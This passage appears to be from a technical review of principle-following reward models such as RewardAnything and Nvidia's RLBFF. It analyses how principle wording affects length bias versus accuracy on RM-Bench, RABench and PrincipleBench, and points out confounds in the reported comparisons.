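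Qwen3-8B, the base model for RewardAnything, has an even smaller difference. Training raised accuracy by 13 points in the easy setting and 10 in the hard one, so the model became much better at recognising correct answers, but training apparently didn't reduce its preference for elaborate style, which was already small. The principle may have kept that preference small, or Qwen3-8B may have had little to begin with. Only a run without the principle could distinguish these explanations, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

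### Which principles worked best

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues test five principles on the same model and the same hard RM-Bench pairs. The principles give different priority to length and accuracy, ranging from "length only" to "accuracy only". This comes closer to measuring the effect of wording than most experiments on prompted judges.

The model's accuracy was 82.5% under a principle to consider only correctness and ignore length, and 81.6% under a principle to consider length only if the answers were equally correct. The two principles should give almost the same result, because each hard pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so the answers are never equally correct.

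A principle that gave length and accuracy equal importance produced notably lower accuracy. The researchers attribute this to unclear priorities, and suggest that the model then behaves more like a traditional reward model. But the drop seems to come at least as much from the model following the principle, which also stated that the worst responses are "short and concise". On a hard pair, that statement would give the model good reason to reject the correct answer. RM-Bench accuracy measures agreement with the benchmark's preference for correctness, so it should fall when the model follows a principle that rewards length.

 

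A second set of principles varied in how clearly they stated their criteria. The vaguest was "Good responses are preferred." Another listed two objectives, accuracy and detail. The most structured put correctness first, used detail and formatting only to break ties, and added that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. The structured principle worked best, and the list of objectives could do worse than the vague principle.

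The researchers conclude that developers should state priorities instead of just listing qualities. That seems sensible, but the result also has a simpler explanation. The listed objectives include detail, and the incorrect answer in a hard pair is the detailed one. The structured principle describes the hard setting almost exactly and specifies the right verdict for it. Some of its advantage must come from this close match, and a structured rule might help less with cases its author hadn't foreseen.

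The experiment shows that the wording of a principle can change how a reward model weighs length against accuracy. It doesn't test a conciseness criterion, because none of these principles favored the shorter of two equally good answers, and no pair contained two correct answers that differed only in padding.

Better principles also helped in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which describes a reward model from DeepSeek. In a preliminary experiment, principles that language models wrote for themselves barely improved their scoring, but it improved significantly when the researchers kept only the principles that led to correct scores. This filter required knowing the right answers, so a developer who writes a rule about verbosity without such a check may see a smaller benefit.

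### Benchmarks for following principles

Yu and colleagues created RABench from the 50 principles they held back from training, to test principles beyond accuracy and length. It contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The same four language models supplied the consensus rankings, and two people checked each one.

On RABench, RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 (82.5%), which helped produce the reference rankings. Three ordinary reward models scored 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4%. The best of them matched Qwen3-8B (71.3%), even though Qwen3-8B can read instructions. A model can evidently do fairly well by favouring answers that are good in general, so the overall score overstates how closely a model follows the principle.

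A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%. The 14.5-point difference between this version and the one with principles is good evidence that principles affect the model's performance. However, the two versions were trained differently, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model principles at test time. It also combines the effects of every kind of principle.

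The closest result to a measure of brevity is the score on style principles, which include "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons". RewardAnything scored 82.1% on them, and the ordinary reward models scored 64.5% to 70.0%. The category also covers many other features of language, so a model could score well while handling concision badly.

PrincipleBench, a smaller benchmark from Nvidia, includes more direct tests of verbosity. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built it from human judgments on seven yes-or-no questions, two of them about whether a response contains repetition or irrelevant information. They kept a judgment only if all three annotators agreed, and a pair only if one response satisfied the principle and the other did not, which left 487 pairs. The human labels are an advantage because labels from language models may reflect those models'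 length bias.

The researchers also trained reward models on principles of this kind. They started from a public dataset in which annotators had explained in writing what was good or bad about a response. A language model extracted principles from these comments, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", and recorded whether the response satisfied each one. The researchers kept only the principles on which annotators agreed, about 33,000. The reward models then learned to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle, so a user can choose the principle when scoring a response.

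They preferred yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale partly because people find it hard to separate a concise response from a very concise one. Yes-or-no labels are more reliable, but two responses can both be labeled concise even when one is twice as long as the other.

Wang and colleagues report top performance on PrincipleBench for their reward models. A model could score well overall and still detect padding poorly, because five of the seven questions concern other faults, such as incorrect information or awkward phrasing. If the pairs were split evenly among the questions, each question would have about 70, and an accuracy of 80% on the repetition pairs would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. To measure the effect of the principle, a researcher could score the repetition pairs twice, once with the principle about repetition and once with an unrelated one, such as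 one about formatting.
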